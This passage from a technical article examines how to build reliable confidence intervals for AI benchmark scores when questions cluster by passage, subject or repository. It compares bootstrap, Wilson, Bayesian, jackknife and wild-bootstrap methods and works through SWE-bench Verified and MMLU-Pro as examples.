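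This variant does less well for the variance components. A cluster with only one question has a residual of zero, so that question gets a residual of zero in every resample. Each passage also keeps its own noise level, so the resamples don't reflect that a different set of passages might have been noisier. This matters most when a few extreme errors dominate the estimate. In the random-slope simulations with chi-squared data, the variant's intervals for σ_e² tended to have low coverage.

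Reluga and colleagues instead built intervals for the expected outcome in each cluster, μ + u_i. They applied their method to household income in the counties of Galicia, Spain. On a benchmark, the equivalent would be a separate interval for the AI model's score on each subject.

The preprint's simulations suggest that the choice of bootstrap matters little when the interval is for a single cluster. Reluga and Sperlich simulated 25 clusters of five, 50 of ten and 75 of 15. Coverage for a single cluster was close to 0.95 with almost every method, even a plain normal approximation, whether or not the data were normal.

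Simultaneous intervals, which must all be correct at once, are harder to get right because a miss in any cluster counts as a failure. An evaluator who publishes a table of subject scores and picks out the worst one needs simultaneous intervals. The bootstrap version finds the largest standardised error across clusters in each resample and sets the width from the distribution of these maxima. With skewed chi-squared effects and errors, the parametric bootstrap's simultaneous intervals had coverage of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.91 in the three designs. Resampling the observed effects and residuals raised this to 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. But the simulations used only equal clusters, and the proof requires the clusters to grow in size as well as in number, so neither is much evidence of coverage for subjects with only a handful of questions.

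### The pool of cluster effects

PREB corrects the residuals for unequal cluster sizes but multiplies all the cluster effects by the same constant, which brings their average variance down to σ_u², or 0.04 in the running example. Before scaling, an estimated effect has a variance of about σ_u² + σ_e²/n_i, which is 0.20 for a one-question cluster and 0.044 for the largest cluster, with 40 questions. After scaling, the variance is still about 0.08 for a one-question cluster, twice that of a true cluster effect, but only 0.018 for the largest cluster.

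The two one-question clusters hold 2% of the questions but supply about 40% of the variance in the pool. If the AI model really is much worse on the largest passage, the evidence for this is strong, yet PREB shrinks that deviation by more than a third and leaves chance results on single questions larger. Carpenter's method does the opposite because it starts from the mixed model's shrunken effects. After reflation, the one-question effects have a variance of about 0.015, compared with about 0.07 for the largest cluster's effect.

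Neither tilt changes the standard error of the score, which depends only on the average variance of the pool. The shape of the pool matters more for σ_u². Mixing noisy and precise averages gives the pool heavier tails than the true effects have. In the running example, its kurtosis is about 4 instead of 3, even if everything is normally distributed. If the true effects are skewed, the noise from small clusters makes the pool less skewed than they are.

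### Reading a benchmark score from the output

PREB's software gives an interval for the mixed model's intercept, which may not be the benchmark score. If the model has a term for question type, the intercept is the expected score on the baseline type. To get an interval for the benchmark score, the evaluator then has to combine the refitted terms in every resample, weighting question types by their share of the benchmark. Even without such terms, the intercept weights clusters differently from the question-weighted mean used on most leaderboards.

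Calculating the question-weighted mean from each set of rebuilt scores doesn't solve this if performance is related to cluster size. PREB still draws cluster effects with equal probability, so it has the same problem here as REB-1. For the AI model that does badly on the cluster of 40, the resampled means centre on 0.73 instead of the observed 0.64.

With ten clusters, the interval is wide enough to include the observed score of 0.64, even though the resampled means centre on 0.73. With more data, it can exclude that score. Suppose the benchmark had ten clusters of each kind instead of one, with the same scores, and the fitted variances equalled those in the running example. The observed score and the centre of the resampled means would stay the same, but the standard error of those means would fall from 0.105 to 0.033. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.67 to 0.80, above the observed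 score.

Switching to the basic bootstrap interval can make the error worse. This interval reflects the resampled values around the original estimate to correct for bias. Tho and colleagues found that it performed much like the percentile interval for the model's own parameters. Here, however, the gap between the estimate of 0.64 and the resampled centre of 0.73 comes from the resampling, not from a bias in the score, so the reflection wrongly moves the centre to 0.55. Shifting the percentile interval to centre on 0.64 would be more sensible, but its width would still be based on the assumption that cluster size and performance are unrelated.

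The cluster bootstrap has none of these problems, because it keeps each passage's size and scores together. Tho and colleagues mention as a caveat that its resamples can differ from the original data in their total number of scores. For a benchmark, this is often an advantage. If a new edition would have new passages with different numbers of questions, the interval should allow for variation in the total.

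Before using PREB for a score, an evaluator should compare the question-weighted and cluster-weighted means and plot cluster averages against cluster size. If there is a clear trend, the cluster bootstrap is the safer choice for the question-weighted mean. If there isn't, PREB's intercept is a reasonable estimate of the common μ, and the same resamples give intervals for the variance components and for comparisons within passages. Both versions assume a linear mixed model. The paper on the first version mentions a future extension to outcomes that aren't continuous, which would include right-or-wrong answers.

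## Do these methods hold when every answer is scored right or wrong?

Most benchmark answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The REB bootstrap and its successors start from a linear mixed model, which assumes that scores can take any value and that errors are independent of the cluster effect. Right-or-wrong scores break both assumptions. This has little effect on the error bar when the average score is middling, but a large effect when an AI model gets nearly everything right.

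### Errors that depend on the cluster

Let p_i be the probability that the AI model answers a question from cluster i correctly. The random-intercept model can still describe the scores, with u_i = p_i − μ as the cluster effect and e_ij = y_ij − p_i as the error. But the error now has only two possible values, 1 − p_i and −p_i, and its variance is

Var(e_ij | p_i) = p_i(1 − p_i)

When each answer is scored right or wrong, the variance of the scores within a passage depends on how often the AI model is right. It is 0.25 for a passage where the model is right half the time and 0.09 for one where it is right 90% of the time. The cluster effect therefore determines the error variance, but REB-type methods draw cluster effects and residuals separately, as if they were unrelated.

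The rebuilt scores are no longer 0 or 1 either. Suppose μ̂ is 0.72 and a passage is assigned a cluster effect of 0.20. If its residuals come from a passage with half the answers right, they are 0.5 and −0.5, so the new scores are 1.42 and 0.42, ignoring the scaling. If they come from a passage with every answer right, they are all zero and every new score is 0.92.

Such donors are common. If the p_i follow a beta distribution (one of a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with the mean and variance of the running example, the AI model gets every question right in about a third of five-question clusters and a fifth of ten-question clusters.

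### Why the average is mostly safe

Resamples with impossible scores can still have the right spread. The error averages zero whatever the value of p_i, so it is uncorrelated with the cluster effect even though it depends on it. Its average variance over clusters is

σ_e² = E(p_i) − E(p_i²) = μ − (μ² + σ_u²) = μ(1 − μ) − σ_u²

The running example's variances, 0.04 and 0.16, satisfy this equation at an accuracy of about 72%. The formula for the variance of the question-weighted mean requires only that the effects and errors be uncorrelated and have these average variances, so PREB and MREB still give this mean the right standard error under the same conditions as before.

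The cluster bootstrap draws from the observed scores, so its resamples contain only zeros and ones. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, resampling whole templates gave coverage of 0.97 for single-attempt accuracy with 50 templates of two problems each. Coverage fell to 0.85 with ten templates of ten problems each, but having few clusters lowers coverage for any kind of score.

The separate draws distort the shape of the distribution. On a passage where the AI model does badly, p_i is usually closer to one half, so the errors vary more, which lengthens the lower tail of the cluster averages. REB-type resamples lose this link between low scores and more variable errors. With ten clusters of ten and the beta distribution above, their cluster averages have about a third less skew than they should.

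Drawing residuals in blocks helps with σ_e² itself. When scores are 0 or 1, the true σ_e² differs between clusters, and taking all of a cluster's residuals from one donor reproduces some of that variation. In the same example, a parametric bootstrap with normal errors gives a standard error for σ̂_e² that is about a quarter too small, while PREB gives one that is about a fifth too large.

Bootstrap intervals for other summaries of the p_i can be badly wrong. Suppose an AI model solves every problem with probability 0.9, and an evaluator runs each problem ten times to estimate the share of problems that the model solves at least 95% of the time. The true share is zero, but the model will solve about 35% of the problems in all ten runs, so resampling the problems gives an interval around 35%. Adding more problems only makes that interval narrower. Ye simulated bootstrap intervals for several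 quantities calculated from observed success rates. For three of four additional targets, the intervals never contained the true value in at least one setting.

### Close to a perfect score

When accuracy is close to 1, a cluster's score can fall far below the overall average but not far above it. This skews the distribution of the average score, so a symmetric interval fits it poorly. With ten clusters of ten questions and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the skewness of the average (zero for a normal distribution) is about −0.2 at 72% accuracy and −1.0 at 95%.

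In the extreme case, an AI model answers every question correctly. Every resample is then also all correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as does Miller's clustered interval. Clustering makes perfect scores more likely. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 0.6% chance of answering 100 independent questions perfectly. That chance rises to 6% with ten clusters of ten, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and beta-distributed p_i, and to 12% with the running example's cluster sizes. Any interval that has zero width at a perfect score misses the true accuracy in that 12% of cases, so its coverage is at most 88%.

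Simulations with independent answers show how much this lowers coverage in small samples. Anglin tested samples of ten answers with a true accuracy of 95%. About 60% of such samples contain no wrong answers, and coverage was 0.40 for the normal interval and 0.38 for the percentile bootstrap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, averaged coverage over a wider range of conditions. For right-or-wrong scores, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 0.69 with 15 scores, 0.80 with 30 and 0.91 with 100. A bias-corrected bootstrap and one with random exponential weights can't help when every observed answer is right, and their coverage with 15 scores was within 0.02 of the percentile bootstrap's.

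A few errors are not enough to measure the correlation between answers. Suppose an AI model gets 98 of 100 questions right, and the questions are in ten clusters of ten. If the two errors are in different clusters, the cluster averages vary slightly less than expected by chance, so the mixed model estimates σ_u² as zero and every cluster effect that PREB draws is zero. The clustered standard error is then 0.013. If both errors are in the same cluster, the estimated intraclass correlation is about 0.11 and the clustered standard error is 0.019.

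The estimated intraclass correlation can also be zero when scores are not high. With ten clusters of ten, normally distributed scores and a true intraclass correlation of 0.05, about a quarter of benchmarks would give an estimate of zero.

### Wilson intervals with an effective sample size

The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, does not collapse at a perfect score. It includes every accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score p̂, where the standard error is calculated from p and not from p̂:

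|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[ n p̂ + z²/2 ± z √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4) ] / (n + z²)

The formula assumes n independent answers. For grouped answers, Anglin follows survey statisticians in replacing n with the effective sample size:

n_eff = p̂(1 − p̂) / Var(p̂)

The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect. In the running example, 100 questions with a design effect of 5.55 give about as precise an estimate as 18 independent ones.

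A second correction accounts for estimating the variance from only a few clusters. It multiplies n_eff by (z/t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. For ten clusters, t is 2.26, which reduces n_eff from 18 questions to 13.5. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, with the design effect held at 5.55 for all three scores.

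| Observed score | Normal, n = 18 | Wilson, n = 100 | Wilson, n = 18 | Wilson, n = 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.93 | 0.63 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 |

An evaluator with real data has to estimate the effective sample size, which is 18 in this example, and common estimates are too high when clusters are unequal. Anglin uses the average cluster size in the design effect, which gives 36. Miller's clustered standard error is too small on average in this example and corresponds to an effective sample size of about 29.

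When a model answers every question correctly, the evaluator cannot estimate the effective sample size from its answers, because the numerator and denominator of the estimate are both zero. The best substitute is probably the design effect of weaker models on the same benchmark. If their errors cluster differently, the interval will be wrong, but it will still be less misleading than one with zero width.

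### Simulations with grouped texts

Anglin tested these intervals on a simulated text classifier, using a population of 2,000 authors with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied between authors according to a beta distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the intraclass correlation was about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of authors. Each sample had between 5 and 50 authors, with an average of either three or 30 texts per author.

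An interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time when there were about 30 texts per author. The table gives the coverage of four better methods with 20 authors. The Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler relative of the Wilson interval, performed similarly. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.015.

| Method | Coverage, 20 authors with about 30 texts each |
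|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 0.930 |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and t correction | 0.947 |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0.917 |
| Two-stage bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0.947 |

Anglin uses the pseudo-counts to keep bootstrap intervals from collapsing. Before resampling, the evaluator adds one fictitious author with two texts, one classified correctly and one incorrectly. Some resamples then include at least one error even if the real data have none. For F1, the fictitious author has four texts, one for each combination of true and predicted category. The fix helped most with very few authors, as expected, since with five authors and three texts each, about a quarter of the samples would contain no errors.

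With three texts per author, both bootstraps with pseudo-counts had coverage close to 0.95, though the two-stage one's intervals were slightly too wide. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster version when authors have only a few texts. For larger clusters, Anglin recommends the analytic interval with both corrections, or the two-stage bootstrap for statistics such as F1 that have no simple formula.

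The two-stage bootstrap's success with 30 texts per author looks like a coincidence. It counts some text-level noise twice, which makes its standard error about 7% too large with 20 authors, and the t correction for 20 clusters would widen an interval by about the same amount. With three texts per author, the standard error is about 20% too large. With 30 texts per author and many more authors, the t correction would become unnecessary, but the two-stage standard error would level off at about 10% too large. The simulations also used only one accuracy and one intraclass correlation. Cluster sizes varied by at most about a third around their average, so the results don't show how well the methods work when clusters are very unequal.

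Pseudo-counts prevent a zero-width interval, but when every answer is right, the interval does not account for correlation within clusters. Suppose an AI model has a perfect score on ten clusters of ten questions. The evaluator adds a fictitious cluster with one right and one wrong answer, then draws 11 clusters with replacement from the 11. The fictitious cluster appears at least three times in 7% of resamples and at least four times in 1%, so the lower end of the 95% interval has three wrong answers out of 86, a score of 0.965. A Wilson interval for 100 independent questions has almost the same lower end, 0.963. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the effective sample size is 36 and the lower end should be about 0.90. If the correlation is 0.74, as Qiu measured for GSM-Symbolic templates, the lower end should be about 0.77.

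The fictitious cluster always has two answers, so it has the least influence when the real clusters are large, which is when grouping matters most. A larger fictitious cluster would have more influence, but Anglin's simulations with grouped texts tested only one size of fictitious cluster.

### How well does the Bayesian alternative travel?

A Bayesian interval can allow for grouping and perfect scores together. The evaluator states in advance how plausible different accuracies and correlations are (the prior), then updates this using the observed answers. Bowyer and colleagues, whose Bayesian interval was the only one to reach its stated coverage for grouped questions, generated each artificial benchmark as follows:

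1. Draw the AI model's overall accuracy θ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a number d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. A larger d makes the clusters more alike.
3. For each cluster, draw an accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), so that the cluster accuracies average θ.
4. Mark each answer as right with the probability for its cluster.

They did this for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using 100 values of θ and 200 datasets for each value. The Bayesian method used the same model. It drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighted each pair by how well it fit the number of right answers in each cluster, and took percentiles of the weighted values of θ.

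Bowyer and colleagues plot coverage for grouped questions but do not state the number or sizes of the clusters, so their results are hard to apply to unequal clusters. They describe the bootstrap as resampling the data but do not mention keeping clusters together. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence against the cluster bootstrap.

The simulated correlations were also very strong. The model's intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which has a median of 0.59 and is below 0.2 in fewer than 2% of the artificial benchmarks. Correlations this strong are realistic for variants of one template but not for tasks from one code repository, for which Qiu estimated 0.037.

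Bowyer and colleagues tested the method with mismatched priors. They generated data with θ concentrated around 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, and then with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, while the method still assumed a uniform prior. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level, but all of these checks drew d from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the method assumed.

A mismatch in d would matter more. Suppose the true intraclass correlation is 0.05, which corresponds to d = 19. Such a value is extremely unlikely under the Gamma(1, 1) prior, and a modest benchmark contains too little information to outweigh the prior. By a rough normal approximation, the Bayesian interval would be about 70% too wide with ten clusters of ten questions, and still about 20% too wide with 100 clusters of ten. The method would therefore keep its coverage but lose much of its ability to distinguish AI models. A prior based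 on correlations measured on similar benchmarks would avoid most of this loss.

A perfect score is compatible with both independent and perfectly correlated answers within a cluster, so the prior on d largely determines the interval. With ten clusters of ten answers, the lower end is 0.96 if the answers within a cluster are independent and 0.72 if they are perfectly correlated.

Like the linear mixed model, the Bayesian model assumes that a cluster's accuracy is unrelated to its size, so it has the same problem when an AI model does badly on the largest cluster.

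### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model is the closest equivalent of the linear mixed model for right-or-wrong answers. It adds the cluster effect to the log-odds of a right answer instead of to the score:

log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = α + b_i, where b_i has mean zero and variance τ²

The log-odds can take any value, but p_i always stays between 0 and 1. The usual version assumes that the b_i are normally distributed. Its parametric bootstrap has five steps:

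1. Fit the model to get α̂ and τ̂.
2. Draw a new b_i for every cluster from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ̂.
3. Convert α̂ + b_i into a probability for each cluster.
4. Draw n_i right-or-wrong answers for the cluster with that probability.
5. Calculate the benchmark score from the new answers, or refit the model, and repeat.

This bootstrap keeps the cluster sizes and produces only zeros and ones. It also restores the link between a cluster's accuracy and its error variance, because step 4 gives each answer a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). It uses no residuals, so it needs no donor clusters.

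The evaluator should not convert α̂ directly into a score, because that estimates the accuracy on a cluster of median difficulty rather than the average accuracy across clusters. With α = 1.2 and τ = 1.2, the p_i have roughly the mean and standard deviation of the running example, 0.72 and 0.20, but converting α alone gives 0.77. The average is lower because hard clusters pull it down more than easy ones can raise it. An interval for α, converted to a score, would therefore be centred about five points too high. Averaging the simulated answers in step 5 avoids this mistake if cluster size is unrelated to performance.

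The normal distribution for b_i can fit badly if an AI model always passes some templates and always fails others. A statistical model with only ability and difficulty terms can also miss some of the variation in real results. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled AI agents' success using the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding a beta-binomial term for extra variation markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use.

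A REB-type version would resample the observed cluster effects instead of assuming that they are normally distributed. Tho and colleagues suggested this extension, but no one appears to have published it since. One obstacle is that REB and PREB start from each cluster's plain average. On the log-odds scale, that average is infinite for any cluster whose answers are all right or all wrong, which includes every one-question cluster. Carpenter's shrunken effects remain finite as long as some answers across the benchmark are right and some are wrong, so they may be a better starting point.

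Both versions would still give an interval of zero width for a perfect score, because the estimate of α grows without limit and every simulated answer is right. In the earlier example with two errors in different clusters, the logistic model also estimates no variation between clusters, so its bootstrap treats all 100 answers as independent.

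## What goes wrong with few clusters or one very large one?

The number of clusters and how evenly the questions are divided among them limit an interval's precision, no matter how many questions there are. In the running example, which has ten clusters of 1 to 40 questions, adding unlimited questions to these clusters in the same proportions would lower the standard error only from 0.105 to 0.097.

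The evaluator also has to estimate that standard error from the same few clusters. With ten clusters of equal size and normally distributed scores, the estimate typically varies by about a quarter from one study to the next. With the sizes in the running example, it varies by nearly half. The estimate is also too small on average, mainly because of the largest cluster.

### How a large cluster pulls the average towards itself

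Miller's clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap both underestimate the variance, as noted earlier, because they compare each cluster with an average that includes it. If w_i = n_i/N is the cluster's share of the questions and ȳ_(−i) is the average of all questions outside it, then

ȳ_i − ȳ = (1 − w_i)(ȳ_i − ȳ_(−i))

Suppose an AI model scores 0.20 higher on the cluster of 40 than on the rest. That cluster has 40% of the questions, so it raises the overall average by 0.08 and deviates from that average by only 0.12. Since the formula squares the deviations, the cluster contributes only 36% as much as it would if the evaluator compared it with the other clusters.

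To find the average effect, let v_i = σ_u² + σ_e²/n_i be the variance of a cluster's average and V the true variance of the overall average. The expected squared deviation is (1 − 2w_i)v_i + V, so the clustered variance is on average

Σ w_i² [(1 − 2w_i)v_i + V]

In the running example this is 0.0069, while V is 0.0111, so the standard error is about 21% too small. The cluster of 40 causes about nine tenths of the shortfall in the variance. With ten equal clusters, the standard error would be only 5% too small. Many programs multiply the variance by D/(D − 1). This removes the bias when clusters are equal, but in the running example it leaves the standard error 17% too small.

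### What the theory requires of the largest cluster

Proofs that clustered intervals work in large samples all limit the size of the largest cluster. Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, show that if scores within a cluster can be correlated in any way, the largest cluster's share of the data must shrink to zero for the average to approach the true value. Equivalently, the effective number of clusters, N²/Σ n_i², must grow without limit.

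A normal distribution for the average requires more. It is sufficient that n_max²/N approaches zero, where n_max is the size of the largest cluster. Hansen and Lee also give a weaker condition for strongly correlated scores. In the random-intercept model, this weaker condition requires the largest cluster's share of Σ n_i² to approach zero. That share is 67% in the running example, compared with 10% for ten equal clusters.

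Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory and Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated tests of regression coefficients that use clustered standard errors, on data where the largest cluster always holds half of the observations. As the number of clusters rose to 201, tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true value more and more often, with the rate rising towards 50%.

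The arithmetic for a plain average suggests why. If one cluster holds a share w of the questions and all the others are tiny, nearly all the error in the average comes from the large cluster. The error is then about 1/(1 − w) times the clustered standard error, whatever the AI model's scores. When w is one half, this ratio is 2, almost exactly the usual cut-off of 1.96. The interval would therefore cover the true average nearly every time if the cluster were slightly smaller, and miss it nearly every time if the cluster were slightly larger.

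No number of clusters is therefore safe in every case. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) say that clustered intervals can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in bad ones. Very small clusters are mostly harmless, but they add little to the effective number of clusters. A sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of 25 clusters, and one with five large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like a sample of five. Tiny clusters can be discounted in this way for the question-weighted mean, but not for the cluster-weighted mean.

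### Heavy-tailed cluster sizes

Adding clusters may not help if the next one drawn could be larger than all the previous ones together. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, study cluster sizes that follow a power law, where the chance of a cluster larger than t falls roughly as t^(−α). If α is below 2, cluster sizes have infinite variance. When scores within clusters are correlated, the cluster totals also have infinite variance, and the largest cluster still matters no matter how many clusters the evaluator adds.

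Chiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the usual t-statistic is normal in large samples only if α, as measured on the cluster totals, equals 2. When α is below 2, the cluster bootstrap is also inconsistent, which means it does not converge to the correct distribution as clusters are added. In their large-sample illustration, nominal 95% intervals cover the true value about 95% of the time when α is 1.75, 91% when it is 1.5 and 75% when it is 1.25. They also tested the data behind 31 articles from two leading economics journals and rejected the assumption of a normal distribution for 24 of them.

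The result is a useful warning for clusters such as code repositories, where a few popular projects can supply most of the available issues, even though no benchmark has cluster sizes with infinite variance and a dozen clusters are too few to estimate α.

As one remedy, Chiang and colleagues propose finding critical values by subsampling. The evaluator repeatedly draws a small subset of the clusters without replacement, calculates each subset's t-statistic around the overall average, and uses the percentiles of these statistics in place of ±1.96. This method keeps the question-weighted mean, but each subset must contain many clusters and still be a small part of the benchmark, which is impossible with ten clusters.

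Their other remedy is to weight each question by 1/n_i, as in the cluster-weighted mean. In simulations with 50 clusters and very heavy-tailed sizes (α = 1), the usual interval for a treatment effect had coverage of 0.73, and the reweighted one 0.93. If performance is related to cluster size, however, the reweighted interval is valid for a different estimand. Randomly discarding questions from large clusters has the same drawback.

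### The jackknife and adjusted critical values

An evaluator who wants to keep the question-weighted mean can correct for the pull of large clusters directly. The leave-one-cluster-out jackknife has three steps:

1. Remove one cluster and average the remaining questions to get ȳ_(−i).
2. Repeat this for every cluster.
3. Calculate the variance as ((D − 1)/D) Σ (ȳ_(−i) − ȳ)².

For a plain average, the jackknife variance estimate equals ((D − 1)/D) Σ w_i² (ȳ_i − ȳ_(−i))², so it compares each cluster with the others instead of with an average that includes it. With clusters of equal size, the estimate is correct on average. In the running example, its expected value is 0.0126, which makes the standard error about 6% too large instead of 21% too small.

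The jackknife can give a considerably larger error bar than the clustered formula. For the AI model that scores 0.40 on the cluster of 40 and 0.80 on the rest, removing the large cluster raises the score from 0.64 to 0.80. The jackknife standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.11 from the clustered formula.

Even after its average size is corrected, the estimated standard error still varies from sample to sample. When the D clusters are equal in size, a t correction with D − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this variation. When they are unequal, the estimate depends mostly on the few largest clusters, so it varies more than this correction allows for.

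Bell and McCaffrey proposed calculating the degrees of freedom from the data's structure. Their method starts from a milder correction than the jackknife, which for a plain average gives the variance Σ w_i² (ȳ_i − ȳ)²/(1 − w_i). It then finds the t distribution whose degrees of freedom match the variability of that estimate. If the working assumption is that scores are independent with equal variance, the degrees of freedom are

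ν = 1 / [ Σ w_i² + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} w_i² w_j² / ((1 − w_i)(1 − w_j)) ]

With equal clusters, ν is exactly D − 1. In the running example, ν is 3.4, so the critical value rises from 2.26 to 2.97. The next table gives each method's coverage for normally distributed scores with the running example's variances. The last column is the typical distance from the average to either end of the interval.

| Method | Coverage, ten clusters of ten | Coverage, clusters of 1 to 40 | Half-width, clusters of 1 to 40 |
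|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, 1.96 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Clustered with D/(D − 1), t with 9 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Jackknife, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Bell–McCaffrey variance and degrees of freedom | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

If the true standard error were known, a half-width of 0.21 would be enough. When it has to be estimated from these ten clusters, the interval must be about 40% wider to be reliable. Much software replaces 1.96 with the usual t value, but this recovers less than half of the missing coverage.

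Simulations by Chiang and colleagues also favour the jackknife over the usual clustered standard error. The simulations used 50 clusters and a critical value of 1.96 for both methods. As cluster sizes became more heavy-tailed, coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.73 with the usual standard error, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 with the jackknife. The intervals were for the effect of a treatment given to ten of the 50 clusters, which is a harder problem than estimating a plain average.

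### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every resample and randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' residuals. Its most reliable version tests one candidate value of μ at a time. For a plain average it works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value m and calculate each cluster's total deviation from it, r_i = n_i(ȳ_i − m).
2. Divide ȳ − m by the clustered standard error to get the observed t-statistic.
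3. For each cluster, keep r_i or flip its sign, with equal probability.
4. Divide the sum of the new totals by N to get an artificial error, δ*. Its standard error is the square root of Σ (r_i* − n_i δ*)²/N², where r_i* is the new total of cluster i. The ratio is a new t-statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and reject m if fewer than 5% of the new t-statistics are at least as large as the observed one, ignoring signs.
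6. The interval consists of all the values of m that the test does not reject.

Ten clusters have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, so the evaluator can try them all instead of sampling them. For the AI model that scores 0.40 on the largest cluster and 0.80 on the others, the interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.80, stopping there because no cluster average is higher. For any candidate above 0.80, all ten deviations are negative, and only two of the 1,024 patterns (all negative and all positive) give a t-statistic as large as the observed one.

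Step 1 measures deviations from m instead of from the observed average, so when m is the true value, a large cluster does not shrink its own deviation by pulling the average toward itself. If cluster averages are also distributed symmetrically around μ, every sign pattern is equally likely, and the test is exact for any number of clusters and any sizes, even heavy-tailed ones. Chiang and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap is inconsistent when sizes are heavy-tailed, but a test can reject true values at the correct rate even if its bootstrap distribution does not converge.

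Symmetry is a strong assumption for right-or-wrong scores near 100%, which are skewed. With six or more clusters, a perfect score still gives an interval of zero width. With five clusters, there are only 32 sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image make up 6.25% of them. The test can then never reject at the 5% level, so the interval is infinitely wide.

*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) recommends random weights with six possible values instead of two when there are fewer than about 12 clusters. This gives more distinct resamples, but the method is no longer exact for an average, as sign flipping is.

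The simulation evidence is for regression coefficients, for which sign flipping is only approximately valid. Djogbenou and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 10 to 200, and the largest cluster's share of the data fell from 21% to 1.6%. With at least 30 or 40 clusters, the version that tests a candidate value by flipping signs rejected true values almost exactly 5% of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues later combined the wild bootstrap with the jackknife and simulated 24 clusters, the largest up to 47 times the size of the smallest. The combined methods did better than the originals, especially when cluster sizes varied greatly.

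### SWE-bench Verified: 12 repositories, fewer than four effective clusters

SWE-bench Verified is about as unbalanced as the running example. Django supplies 231 of its 500 programming tasks, SymPy 75, Sphinx 44, Matplotlib 34, scikit-learn 32, Astropy and xarray 22 each, pytest 19, Pylint 10, Requests 8, seaborn 2 and Flask 1. The squared sizes sum to 64,600, and Django accounts for 83% of that. The effective number of clusters is therefore 500²/64,600, or 3.9.

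If the correlation within repositories is 0.037, as Qiu estimates, the design effect is 5.7. Calculating it from the average repository size would give only 2.5. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, the naive margin of error is 3.5 points and the correct one is 8.4. The clustered formula gives about 6 points because its standard error is on average 29% too small. The Bell–McCaffrey method has 3.3 degrees of freedom here and typically gives about 11 points.

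These figures apply if the 12 repositories represent a larger population of software projects. They are also rough, because Qiu's correlation comes from the same 12 repositories and is uncertain. If the correlation were half as large, the design effect would be 3.4.

Django has so much weight that an evaluator could get a more precise score by discarding tasks. Keeping at most 44 tasks per repository would remove 218 of the 500, yet the standard error would fall from 4.3 points to 3.5. Giving Django's tasks less weight would have a similar effect without discarding any data. Weighting every repository equally would go too far, because the single Flask task would then determine a twelfth of the score, and the standard error would rise to 5.1 points. Any of these changes also alters the estimand if models do better or worse on Django than on the other repositories.

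### MMLU-Pro: 14 subjects and the gaps between models

MMLU-Pro has few clusters but no dominant one. Each of its 14 subjects has between 381 and 1,351 questions, and the effective number of clusters is 12.6. If a new edition might cover other subjects, the small number of subjects limits how well the benchmark can distinguish between two models.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the May 2026 study mentioned earlier, examined this for ten leading models on a public leaderboard of open models. For each of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, it takes the difference between the two models' scores on every question. It calls a pair resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This requires an observed gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than ordinary significance.

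Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine pairs unresolved, and clustering by subject left six. The correlation within subjects was usually tiny (median 0.001, range about zero to 0.036), because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. But the average subject has 859 questions, so even these correlations gave a median design effect of 1.9. The table shows the two pairs that became unresolved.

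| Pair | Gap in points | Correlation within subjects | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-2.4-rys-78b and Reflection-70B | 6.6 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.9 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 |

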